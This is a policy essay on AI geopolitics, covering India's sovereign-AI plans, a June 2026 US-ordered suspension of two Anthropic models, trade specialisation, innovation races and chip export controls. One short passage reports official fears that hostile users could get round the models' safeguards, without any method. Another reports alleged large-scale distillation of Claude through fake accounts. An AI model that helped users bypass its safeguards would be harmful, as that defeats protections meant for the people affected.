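India's need for its own models depends heavily on how easily an Indian company could switch models. A homework app might switch from Gemini to another model in a day, so it would risk little by depending on Google. A bank that had built its security testing around one unusually capable model might have no good replacement. That need is therefore strongest in defence, essential public services and critical infrastructure, and weak for most consumer apps.

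*The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle* (Suri 2025), a Carnegie India paper, argues that the government has concentrated too much on chips and neglected talent, data and research. Nearly all of India's top AI researchers went abroad in 2019, and in 2022 only about a fifth stayed. Foreign platforms hold most of the data Indians produce online, and Sarvam had so little good data in Indian languages that it turned to synthetic data. India spends 0.6% of its GDP on research and development, compared with 2.4% in China.

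The idle GPUs are good evidence for Suri's view. Rhodium Group, a research firm cited by Financial Express, finds that few Indian start-ups train models and most build applications on foreign clouds. More chips alone would not change that. But at the frontier, a lack of chips and money would still hold India back even if its best researchers came home. Paras Chopra, who founded the research lab Lossfunk, wrote in a post, "Building a Fable-class model is a compute and funding game," which Financial Express quoted in *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate*.

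Palit and Kaur favour public-private partnerships, open models and gradual improvement. Singapore has taken a cheaper version of this approach, adapting existing models to South-East Asian languages. Sarvam did much the same when it adapted Mistral Small in 2025, and the Silicon Valley investor Deedy Das called the result "embarrassing". National pride may have made this method harder to defend in India than in Singapore.

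### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. To ensure compliance, Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

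Officials feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen was narrow, exposed only minor software flaws that were already known, and achieved nothing that other public models couldn't.

The timing was awkward for India. It had gained access to Mythos Preview earlier that month, according to the Indian news site The Wire, and selected Indian organisations were evaluating the model for cybersecurity. TCS had just announced a partnership with Anthropic that included 50,000 Claude licences. India is Claude's second-largest market, with 5.8% of its use.

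Neehar Pathare, who runs the Indian security company 63SATS Cybertech, said that without Mythos, fixing software flaws would take weeks instead of hours. *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026) also quotes Pankit Desai of Sequretek, who thought losing Mythos was a setback but losing Fable hardly mattered. Anthropic's older models remained available throughout.

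In late June, the US government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It then lifted the controls, and both models were available again to their earlier users by 1 July, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

The suspension showed that access can disappear within hours for reasons unrelated to India. American customers lost the models too, but they regained access first, which is more worrying for Indian companies than the suspension itself. A longer suspension on the same terms would have left Indian banks without a tool that their American competitors had.

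It's less clear that India should respond by training large models from scratch. Sarvam 105B could not have replaced Mythos. An open-weight model would have come closer, because the best ones were only four to seven months behind the frontier on AISI's hacking tests. Nobody abroad can switch off a copy that runs on an Indian company's own servers. But the strongest of these models are Chinese, so India would rely on a rival for new versions and would need to check each one for hidden flaws.

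### Between Washington and Beijing

India responded to the suspension by looking for more options. Officials said they would raise access with Washington, and the government began planning AI infrastructure under domestic control (Kumar, *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*). President Emmanuel Macron said that France and India were exploring closer cooperation on AI (Kapoor, 2026, *National Security vs AI Access*). *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes proposals for a fund of $5 billion a year. That would be more than 20 times the Mission's average annual budget. The government was already planning a larger second phase of the Mission before June, so the suspension strengthened an existing policy.

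India still works closely with the United States. At the February summit it joined Pax Silica, a US-led coalition to secure supplies of chips and other AI technology. It has welcomed investments of about $35 billion from Amazon, $17.5 billion from Microsoft and $15 billion from Google, and given foreign cloud companies a 20-year tax holiday, which it later extended to Indian ones. American companies compete hard for Indian users. OpenAI has offered ChatGPT Go free for a year, and Google sells a Gemini plan for about $2 a month. Indian developers can hardly match those prices. Analysts at Bernstein warned that India's openness to US companies could crowd out Indian developers before they reached a useful size.

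India's relations with China are much worse, and it banned TikTok soon after a deadly clash on their border. But there is little sign that India is building AI mainly in response to Chinese military progress. DeepSeek gave Indian officials an example to copy, and Chinese open models give Indian companies a cheap alternative to American ones. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, said in October 2026 that proprietary models risked sending Indian data abroad. He favoured a "judicious mix" of measures to preserve India's autonomy, according to Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*. The government is turning towards open models that Indians can run themselves.

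The government's other spending also suggests that it is seeking independence over the long term. In July 2026 it approved ₹127,500 crore for a second semiconductor programme, about 12 times the IndiaAI Mission's budget. A processor under development at IIT Madras, a leading engineering school, isn't due before 2028. These investments could make it harder to cut India off from chips in the 2030s, but they would make little sense as an attempt to reach AGI in the next two years.

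India is hedging by buying from the United States, keeping open models available as a substitute, and paying for a domestic industry in case both fail. That industry is still small, and most of the AI that Indians use is foreign, so India is also a market that others compete to supply. David Sacks defines winning as getting the world to run on American technology, and by that definition India is one of the largest markets to win. It isn't yet a competitor whose progress could push the United States and China to take more risks. That could change if the Mission's second phase gave one developer tens of thousands of connected chips and the money to keep replacing them.

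## Do countries specialise in different sectors instead?

Countries do specialise in different parts of AI, but the United States and China still compete directly for the best models and the chips they need. American companies lead in frontier models, chip design and cloud services. China leads in robots and open-weight models, and India exports software services. The most advanced chips depend on factories and machines in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Trade between countries that specialise normally makes them all richer, but a country may still refuse to trade with a rival because the rival would gain more or might one day stop selling.

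### Trade when one country is better at everything

A country can gain from trade even if it makes everything more efficiently than its partner. Suppose one unit of resources lets country A produce 10 frontier models or 5 robots, while country B can produce 4 of either. A is better at both, but it gives up two models for every robot it builds, while B gives up only one. B therefore has a comparative advantage in robots, meaning that it gives up less to make them, and A has one in models.

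Give each country 10 units of resources, and suppose that without trade each splits them evenly.

| | A's models | A's robots | B's models | B's robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 50 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Output if B makes only robots and A makes mostly models | 90 | 5 | 0 | 40 |
| After A buys 20 robots for 30 models | 60 | 25 | 30 | 20 |

Both countries end up with as many robots as before and 10 more models. Any exchange rate between one and two models per robot would leave both better off, and the rate determines which gains more.

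Nobody can observe these trade-offs directly in a real economy, so economists infer them from what countries sell. The usual measure is revealed comparative advantage (RCA), which the World Bank's *Trade Indicators* defines like this:

RCA = (the sector's share of the country's exports) ÷ (the sector's share of world exports)

If robots make up 2% of a country's exports and 1% of world exports, the country's RCA in robots is 2. Anything above 1 counts as a specialisation. Researchers use the same formula for patents, investment and scientific papers. *AI Specialization for Pathways of Economic Diversification* (2021) uses it rather than raw export values because countries as large as the United States and China export a lot of almost everything. But a high RCA doesn't show that a country is the best at making a product. In the example, B has an RCA above 1 in robots, although A makes them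 more efficiently.

### How rivalry can spoil a good deal

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe an AI arms race with a rivalry coefficient, ψ (the Greek letter psi). Each country's payoff is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's. The formula works equally well for gains from trade:

payoff = own gain − ψ × rival's gain

At ψ = 0 a country cares only about its own gain, and at ψ = 1 a rival's gain hurts it as much as an equal gain of its own helps. In the example above, a price of 1.6 models per robot would give A a gain of 2 and B a gain of 3. At ψ = 0.5, A's payoff is 2 − 1.5 = +0.5, so it accepts the trade. At ψ = 0.8, its payoff is 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, so it refuses, even though the trade would make it richer. A's payoff is zero at ψ = 2/3, and it refuses the trade at any higher ψ.

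A could also ask for a better price. If the two countries share the gains equally, each gets 2.5, and at ψ = 0.8 each has a payoff of 2.5 − 2 = +0.5. As long as ψ is below 1 for both, some division of the gains gives both a positive payoff. If ψ is 1 for both, any price that makes one side's payoff positive makes the other's negative.

A has less reason to refuse to trade when B has other trading partners. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argued that concern about a rival's larger gain can obstruct cooperation between two states, but matters much less when there are more than two. If B could gain 2.5 by selling its robots to a third country, then at ψ = 0.8 refusing would give A a payoff of −0.8 × 2.5 = −2. That is worse than the −0.4 from trading, because A would give up its own gain while barely reducing B's.

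In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, by Grieco, Powell and Snidal, Joseph Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions left out the argument they were supposed to test. For AI, much depends on the product. The United States and a few close partners make nearly all the machines needed for advanced chips, so they can deny China machines it can't easily buy elsewhere, whereas a country that refuses to buy Chinese robots mostly goes without them.

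Political hostility also appears to reduce trade in general. *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025) estimates that worsening relations between countries have offset much of the increase in trade from lower tariffs. The estimate comes from a model of trade as a whole, so it does not measure ψ for AI.

### Who does what

Trade data cover the physical side of AI best. *Mapping AI Economic Complexity* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) calculated revealed comparative advantage for 103 kinds of goods that help to make AI possible, such as memory chips and the instruments that inspect chips. In 2023 China specialised in 66 of them, Japan in 64, Germany in 61, the United States in 53, Taiwan in 52 and South Korea in 40. Germany's high rank suggests that many of these goods also have uses outside AI, so the counts don't measure specialisation in AI alone.

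America's RCA for the whole group of goods was only 0.86. These goods made up 12.4% of world exports, so they must have been about 10.7% of American exports. This is poor evidence that the United States is weak in AI, because customs data credit a chip to the place that ships it, so an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan counts as Taiwanese. The figures also leave out software and services.

American companies are strongest in these missing categories. They make the best frontier models, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google had just over 60% of the world market for cloud infrastructure in 2025. Edward Fishman, a former US sanctions official, wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2026 that Nvidia, which designs chips and pays others to make them, has more than 85% of the market for AI chips.

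China's clearest specialisation is in robots. Its factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026). Exame's *China lidera instalação de robôs industriais com 354 mil novas unidades* (2026) reports that American factories installed nearly 38,500. China's larger manufacturing sector explains only part of the gap. China does roughly 30% of the world's manufacturing, so its share of robot installations is about twice its share of manufacturing. The United States does about a sixth of the world's manufacturing but installs only 6% of the robots, less than half its manufacturing share.

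China also makes many of these robots. Chinese suppliers sold 195,000 at home in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Those domestic sales alone equal nearly a third of all the robots installed worldwide that year. But China has only 166 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, according to The Robot Report, compared with 1,220 in South Korea, 449 in Germany and 446 in Japan. The American figure is also higher than China's. Many industrial robots only repeat a programmed movement, so counting them measures automation better than it measures AI.

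In software, China specialises in open-weight models. Brookings reports that developers have recently uploaded more new models built from Chinese foundation models than from American ones. Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. China has plentiful electricity but can export little of it directly. It can instead use that electricity to manufacture goods or run AI services in Chinese data centres, and sell those abroad.

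The trade body NASSCOM estimates that India exports more than $200 billion of software and other IT services a year, about half the value of its goods exports. Computer services make up only a few per cent of world exports, so India's revealed comparative advantage (RCA) in them must be far above 1. Most of this work is writing, testing and running software for foreign companies, and little of it is AI. But the work gives India millions of people who know how to fit new software into an existing business.

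The chip supply chain is the most specialised part of the industry. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea each do work in it that the others could not quickly take over. Nvidia designs chips in California, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only firm that sells the extreme-ultraviolet equipment needed for the most advanced chips. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, supply most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

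The Gulf states have cheap energy and a lot of money, and want to host data centres. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and American companies announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, though its first phase was to be only 0.2 gigawatts. The full campus would be larger than India's total data-centre capacity a year after the announcement. It needs American chips, and the US government decides how many it may have. In November 2025 the US government authorised the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

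### How stable is the pattern?

Specialisations that depend on skills and factories tend to last. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted almost 500,000 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics and calculated each country's revealed comparative advantage in each topic. The United States specialised in many topics, especially language and robotics; China in computer vision and older statistical methods; and Japan in robotics and manufacturing. Countries usually added topics close to those they already knew, where two topics were close if the same people tended to publish on both. For example, a country strong in object recognition would be more likely to move into 3D vision than into machine translation.

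Such changes took about a decade. China already specialised in computer vision in the 2000s, while the United States came to specialise in language only in the 2010s. The papers end before ChatGPT's release, so they don't cover how the boom in language models has changed either country's research. A country's research specialities can also differ from its industrial ones. American universities and companies published more than their share of robotics papers, but China installed more robots.

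Patent data show a similar pattern. *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that countries' specialisations within AI mostly matched their broader technological strengths, and rarely developed before them. The one exception among the fields it examined was South Korea's sustained specialisation in speech analysis.

The trade evidence is weaker. Moon and colleagues scored countries by how similar their successful exports were to the AI-related goods they did not yet specialise in. Countries that scored 0.1 higher in 2007–2011 increased AI-related goods' share of their exports by about 1.6 percentage points more, on average, by 2019–2023. But the score did not reliably predict how many new goods a country would start to specialise in. Countries often seem to sell more of what they already make well without moving into anything new.

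Robot-making has changed faster. Chinese suppliers' share of their home market rose from 47% in 2023 to 57% in 2024, according to China Daily, then fell to 55% in 2025 as foreign suppliers grew faster. One year's decline is weak evidence of a trend, but it shows that a national strategy doesn't guarantee steady gains.

Open-weight models may be the least stable specialisation. Meta's Llama was the standard choice until Alibaba's Qwen overtook it, and Alibaba could stop publishing its best models at any time, whereas a robot factory takes years to build. Chinese labs have also learned to get good results from few chips partly because of American export controls. If they could buy all the chips they wanted, they would probably train larger models, and the two countries' industries would look more alike.

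The United States and China already overlap a good deal. The American companies Waymo and Tesla are among the world leaders in self-driving cars, which China is also pushing hard, and several Chinese labs are trying to catch up with the leading American models. The two countries aren't dividing up the AI industry the way A and B divide up models and robots.

### Dependence as a weapon

A country that specialises in a sector can threaten to stop selling to others. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why only a few countries have this power. Business networks tend to grow around hubs because new users prefer the service that others already use. Most hubs are in rich countries, especially the United States. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

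Banks around the world, for example, send payment instructions through a messaging service called SWIFT. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States used SWIFT data to trace money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. The internet similarly let American intelligence agencies monitor foreign communications, but the United States had no legal means to cut whole countries off from it. A country that hosts a hub can exploit it only if it has laws and agencies that can control it.

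AI offers both kinds of power. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can record what foreign users ask the model, and the company's government might demand those records. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was an example of the chokepoint effect.

Fishman argues that a country needs a near monopoly, not just a market lead, to create a chokepoint. By that standard, much of the specialisation in AI does not create chokepoints.

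| Product | Who could withhold it | What a buyer could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | The United States, through Nvidia's share of more than 85% | Chinese chips, which are weaker and scarce |
| Machines for the most advanced chips | The Netherlands, often under American pressure | Older machines, which produce more faulty chips |
| Refined rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics) | China, with roughly 90% of the world's refining | Stockpiles, until new refineries open |
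| Closed frontier models | The United States | Open-weight models some months behind |
| Industrial robots | No single country | Japanese, European or Chinese robots |
| Open-weight models | Nobody, once the buyer has a copy | The copy it already has |

Rare earths have changed the balance. Farrell and Newman argued in *The Weaponized World Economy* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) that the United States was discovering what it was like to be the target of economic coercion. In June 2025, Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, complained that China had "cornered the market" in rare earths, as Farrell notes in *The twilight of tech unilateralism* (Programmable Mutter).

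Countries that fear a chokepoint try to reduce their dependence on it. When the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers in 2018, China began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Its latest Five-Year Plan emphasises self-reliance in robotics and, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), steers AI research towards physical uses. The United States has subsidised domestic chip factories since 2022, and in 2025 its defence department bought a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer. India is funding chip factories and, under the IndiaAI Mission, its own AI models.

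The BCG Henderson Institute (2026), a consultancy's think tank, concludes that the American and Chinese AI industries are increasingly incompatible, and that companies elsewhere may have to choose between them. It also says that China keeps closing the gap in computing power, but this is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's chip data for 2026.

Self-sufficiency works like insurance. In the earlier example, A gains 10 models a year from trade at the middle price. Suppose that a cut-off in its supply of robots would set A back by the equivalent of 40 models that year. Making its own robots is then worthwhile if the chance of a cut-off in any year is above 20%, the point at which the expected gain from trade equals the expected loss (0.8 × 10 = 0.2 × 40). A government that has just seen a rival use a chokepoint will raise its estimate of that chance. Using a chokepoint therefore encourages the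 target to become less dependent on it, as Farrell and Newman warned, and both sides then have less to lose from another dispute.

### Could general AI erase these advantages?

If AI could do almost any job, the skills of a country's workers might stop mattering. Catalini and colleagues argue that competition will push the price of any task with measurable results towards the cost of the computing power needed to do it. Their example is a taxi ride, where most of the fare used to pay the driver. Human experts would keep their value mainly where somebody has to check the AI's work and accept liability for it.

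Indian software services look especially exposed to AI. Suppose a day of software testing costs $40 in India and $300 in the United States, and an AI system can do the same work for $2 in either country. The result doesn't depend on these invented prices. The Indian firm loses its wage advantage, and competition depends instead on cheap computing power, of which India has little. Indian firms could sell software checking, but people usually learn to check software by first doing the routine work that AI would take over.

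Comparative advantage depends on relative costs, so it is harder to eliminate than this suggests. If AI made A ten times as productive at everything, A could make 100 models or 50 robots with one unit of resources. It would still give up two models for each robot it made, so B should still make the robots. The gains from trade would disappear only if AI helped A more in one sector than in the other. If A could make 10 robots per unit instead of 5, but still only 10 models, it would give up one model per robot, as B does, and neither would gain by trading. If A could make 20 robots, it should make the robots and buy models from B.

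General AI would therefore be more likely to change what countries specialise in than to end specialisation. But a comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a good income, so the change could still be very painful for India. Mines, power stations and chip factories would also stay where they are for some time. Catalini and colleagues think that physical shortages are really shortages of knowledge, which AI could resolve. However, their paper is a theoretical model, and a country that knew exactly how to refine rare earths would still have to build a refinery.

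### Does adoption matter more than invention?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks governments pay too much attention to who invents a technology first. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers make a country powerful by spreading through its whole economy, which takes decades. In his view, a country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology, more than it needs a few brilliant laboratories.

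Ding supports this with evidence from three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in the chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy after spreading machine tools and standardised parts through many industries and training mechanical engineers to use them. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but it failed to overtake the United States, which was better at using computers throughout the economy.

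Part of the reason is that a country can gain more from using an older model widely than from using the best one narrowly. Suppose the best AI makes a firm 20% more productive and an older model makes it 15% more productive. If firms using the best AI produce a fifth of one country's output, its economy gains 4%. If firms using the older model produce three-fifths of another's, that economy gains 9%. The first country would need to raise its share to 45% to catch up. Wider adoption would help it more than an even better model would.

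On this view, China's AI Plus targets and its robots could matter more than being some months behind at the frontier. But Ding himself argued in a 2023 article that China was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, and its low number of robots per worker suggests this is still partly true. India has many of the engineers he considers important, but a lot of them work for foreign clients, whose economies get much of the benefit.

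The historical cases may be a poor guide if AI can speed up its own adoption. Factories took decades to make good use of electric motors because people had to redesign the buildings and learn new ways of working, whereas an AI agent might one day reorganise a firm's software and train its staff within months. An intelligence service can also use a new hacking model on the day it gets one, without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt AI. That is why Beijing reacted so strongly to Mythos despite its plans for adoption.

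## Does rivalry between states speed up AI development?

Rivalry between states probably speeds up American AI development a little, mainly by helping the industry get faster permits and lighter regulation. Its effect on China is mixed. Competition with America has brought Chinese companies state money and a sense of urgency, but American chip controls have made it harder for them to train large models. The controls could slow China for the next few years but leave it with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s.

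### Why a race raises effort

Economists have modelled innovation races since the 1970s. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, each firm decides at the start how much to spend on research. Spending more makes an early discovery more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The first firm to succeed takes the prize.

Suppose a discovery is worth $100 billion to whoever makes it first. Spending $25 billion brings it in four years on average, and spending twice as much halves the wait. Developers count money received a year later as worth about 10% less. If a developer's chance of success per year is h, its rival's is k and the loser gets L billion dollars when the winner finishes, then:

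expected profit = (100h + Lk) ÷ (0.1 + h + k) − 100h

The last term is what the developer spends. If each developer chooses the h that gives it the highest profit, the results are:

| | Spending by each | Total spending | Average wait for the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | $22 billion | $22 billion | 4.6 years |
| Two developers, loser gets nothing | $24 billion | $49 billion | 2.1 years |
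| Two developers, loser gets $60 billion | $15 billion | $30 billion | 3.3 years |

In the example, a winner-takes-all race cuts the wait by more than half and more than doubles the cost. If second place is worth $60 billion, the rivals have much less reason to hurry. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that such competition can make research faster than it should be, because each firm ignores the losses its success causes the others. The two rivals in the winner-takes-all race expect a combined profit of about $34 billion, compared with $47 billion for a single developer.

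Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied races in which competitors can see each other's progress. Effort tends to be greatest when competitors are level, and one that falls far behind may give up. For example, if staying in a race for a $100 billion prize costs $20 billion, a country with an even chance of winning expects to gain $30 billion, so it stays. A country with a 10% chance expects to lose $10 billion, so it leaves, and the leader can slow down.

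India behaves much like this distant follower, since it has invested in other parts of AI. China is only months behind, close enough that the theory predicts strong effort from both sides. Fear for its security might keep China competing even if it were much further behind. The leading American labs are even closer to each other, so the theory predicts that they push each other hardest.

These older models end with a discovery, whereas AI developers can keep improving their systems. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers who each decide when to stop advancing a technology, weighing profit against the risk of disaster. In the model, the two competitors always take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, even if each sees immediately when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh add that the model may also apply to the United States and China.

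### What Apollo bought

NASA's share of federal spending rose from about 0.5% in 1960 to 4.4% in 1966, then fell to 2.3% in 1969 and about 1% in 1975. Rivalry with the Soviet Union clearly caused the rise. The fall is harder to interpret because it began three years before the Moon landing, when NASA had already built most of its rockets and launch facilities and the Vietnam War was competing for money. But while rivalry brought the landing forward, it didn't create a lasting reason to go back. After the United States won the race, no president asked for another programme on that scale, and the last Apollo astronauts left the Moon in 1972.

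*Moonshot*, a study by the economists Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley, examined how space-race spending affected local industry. They used declassified intelligence on Soviet space technology to find places likely to win contracts because of the rivalry, not just because they were already growing. Manufacturing output, employment and investment rose in the industries that worked on space. The gains were about as large as those from other kinds of government spending, so they do not show that a technological race is an especially good way to make a region richer.

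An AI program that received the same share of the federal budget as Apollo did at its peak would get about $310 billion a year, out of a budget of roughly $7 trillion. The largest American technology companies are expected to invest more than twice that in 2026. Their spending is also less likely than Apollo's to collapse if America wins the race, because they are building for customers who would still be there. Disappointing sales would threaten that spending more than China losing the race would.

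### How much of the AI spending is due to China?

Most American spending in 2025 and 2026 would probably have happened without China, because American companies are mostly competing with each other and were already building on a huge scale when Chinese companies were far behind. Even if fear of China accounted for only a tenth of the $764 billion projected for 2026, that would be $76 billion, three-quarters of what China's largest technology companies are expected to invest. A tenth seems more plausible to me than a half, but both are guesses.

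Rivalry may matter more for how quickly companies can use their money. Suppose faster permits cut the time to build a data centre from three years to two and a half. If computing power doubles every year, getting all of it six months earlier gives companies 41% more at any given date (2^0.5 ≈ 1.41). The real effect must be smaller, because many projects are waiting for chips, transformers or a grid connection instead of a permit. Still, the government has justified easing permits by the need to beat China, and companies might have waited longer without that argument.

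Rivalry with the United States probably accounts for a larger share of the effort in China, since officials there increased their support in response to American models and chip controls. But Chinese companies also compete fiercely with each other, so rivalry with the United States can't explain all of their spending either.

### Learning from the leader

A follower can move faster than the leader did because it already knows what works. It can read the leader's papers, hire the leader's staff and avoid repeating its failed experiments. Knowledge also flows from China to America, since anyone can study the models and methods that DeepSeek publishes. In the example above, easy copying would raise the value of second place and so reduce the reward for finishing first. Companies can protect that reward by publishing less.

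The most disputed kind of spillover is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American developers complain that Chinese labs do it to their models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fake accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

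OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice, and a White House office issued a memo about it. According to Anthropic, a state-owned Chinese publication called distillation a "back door" on which the country's labs depend, and a former ByteDance researcher said it saved the labs from building their own data pipelines. The Chinese government calls the accusations groundless and says Washington is trying to hold Chinese companies back.

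Distillation alone cannot explain how close China is to the United States. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion, less than half a per cent of the 7.5 trillion that India's Socket AI used to train a much smaller model than China's best. But late in training, good examples of reasoning and programming help far more than random text, so even a small number could save months of work. The figures on distillation come from Anthropic, which sells the model being copied, and outsiders cannot easily check them. Anthropic has also asked Congress to clarify that unauthorised distillation is illegal, which suggests that existing law is unclear.

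### Chip controls, move by move

The United States has tried to win the race by slowing China down, limiting its access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. China has looked for ways around the limits and has restricted minerals that American industry needs.

| Date | American move | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on advanced chips and chip-making equipment | Nvidia sells China modified chips; Chinese companies increasingly rent chips abroad |
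| October 2023 | Tighter limits that catch the modified chips | Nvidia designs the much weaker H20 for China |
| December 2024 | Limits on more equipment and on fast memory | China bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Broad tariffs | China restricts seven rare earths |
| September to November 2025 | Blacklist extended to affiliates of listed companies, then the extension suspended for a year | China widens its rare-earth controls in October, then suspends them for a year |
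| January 2026 | Some H200 sales allowed | Beijing holds back imports, and few chips arrive |
| November 2026 | Licences required for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | China threatens countermeasures but keeps its mineral ban suspended |

The first rules covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by slowing the connections in its A800 and H800 chips while leaving their processing power largely intact. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits. It replaced the test for connection speed with one for processing power relative to chip size, and it also covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*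 (2026), the bureau had to confirm in May 2026 that these subsidiaries were still covered, because a change to another rule had left some doubt.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls further up the supply chain, restricting more of the equipment China needs to make advanced chips and the fast memory those chips need. A month later the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), as the rule was formally titled, extended controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration shelved it before anyone enforced it. That allowed Chinese companies to go on renting chips they couldn't buy.

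China replied with export controls on minerals, which helped push Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war. China produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). As part of the truce that followed, Washington suspended its blacklist of affiliates until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

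On 24 November 2026 China extended the suspension of its mineral ban by two months, to 27 January. It kept a separate ban on sales for American military use, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Exporters also still need licences, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China can therefore quickly tighten supplies again if the truce fails. The minerals probably affect the AI race more by discouraging new American controls than by stopping American companies from building data centres.

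### The H200 chips that mostly never arrived

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let China buy Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, in return for a 25% payment to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that the bureau would refuse such sales with a case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, exporters could send China at most half as many of a given chip as they sold for use in the United States, and had to show that the sales wouldn't delay American orders.

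Companies asked to sell China 3.4 million chips, and officials approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). About 31% of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 2.5 million of Nvidia's H100s, or about an eighth of the computing power of the world's leading AI chips. The 879,000 chips that the US approved for sale to China would have raised that by about 35% if they had all arrived, counting each as one H100. But none had arrived by May 2026, and in July a Commerce Department official said that there had been very few shipments, according to Outlook India's *US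 Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China.

Beijing was partly responsible for Nvidia's low sales in China. It withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong and urged companies to buy Chinese chips, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. For several months, both governments were keeping Nvidia's chips out of China, so we can't use the low sales to measure how much damage American controls alone were doing.

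### Closing the data-centre loophole

Chinese companies could still use American chips by renting them in other countries, especially Malaysia. On 16 November 2026 Washington announced that overseas data centres would need a licence to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. The rule measures this power by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit of 12 million equals about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit also applies to linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a large cluster across several buildings.

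Operators that already serve Chinese companies have until February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. This exemption could be hard to police, because ByteDance and Alibaba train advanced models as well as running video apps and shops. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* adds that shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences too, with exceptions for American companies.

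The Institute for Progress estimates that rented chips abroad provide about 24% of China's AI computing power, according to *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Mint. Losing all of it would set China's computing power back by about five months if that power doubles every year (log₂(1 ÷ 0.76) ≈ 0.4 years), or three months if it triples. The institute expected the share to reach a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, which would raise the delay to seven months if computing power doubles every year. The delay to China's best models could be shorter if companies moved chips from serving users to training.

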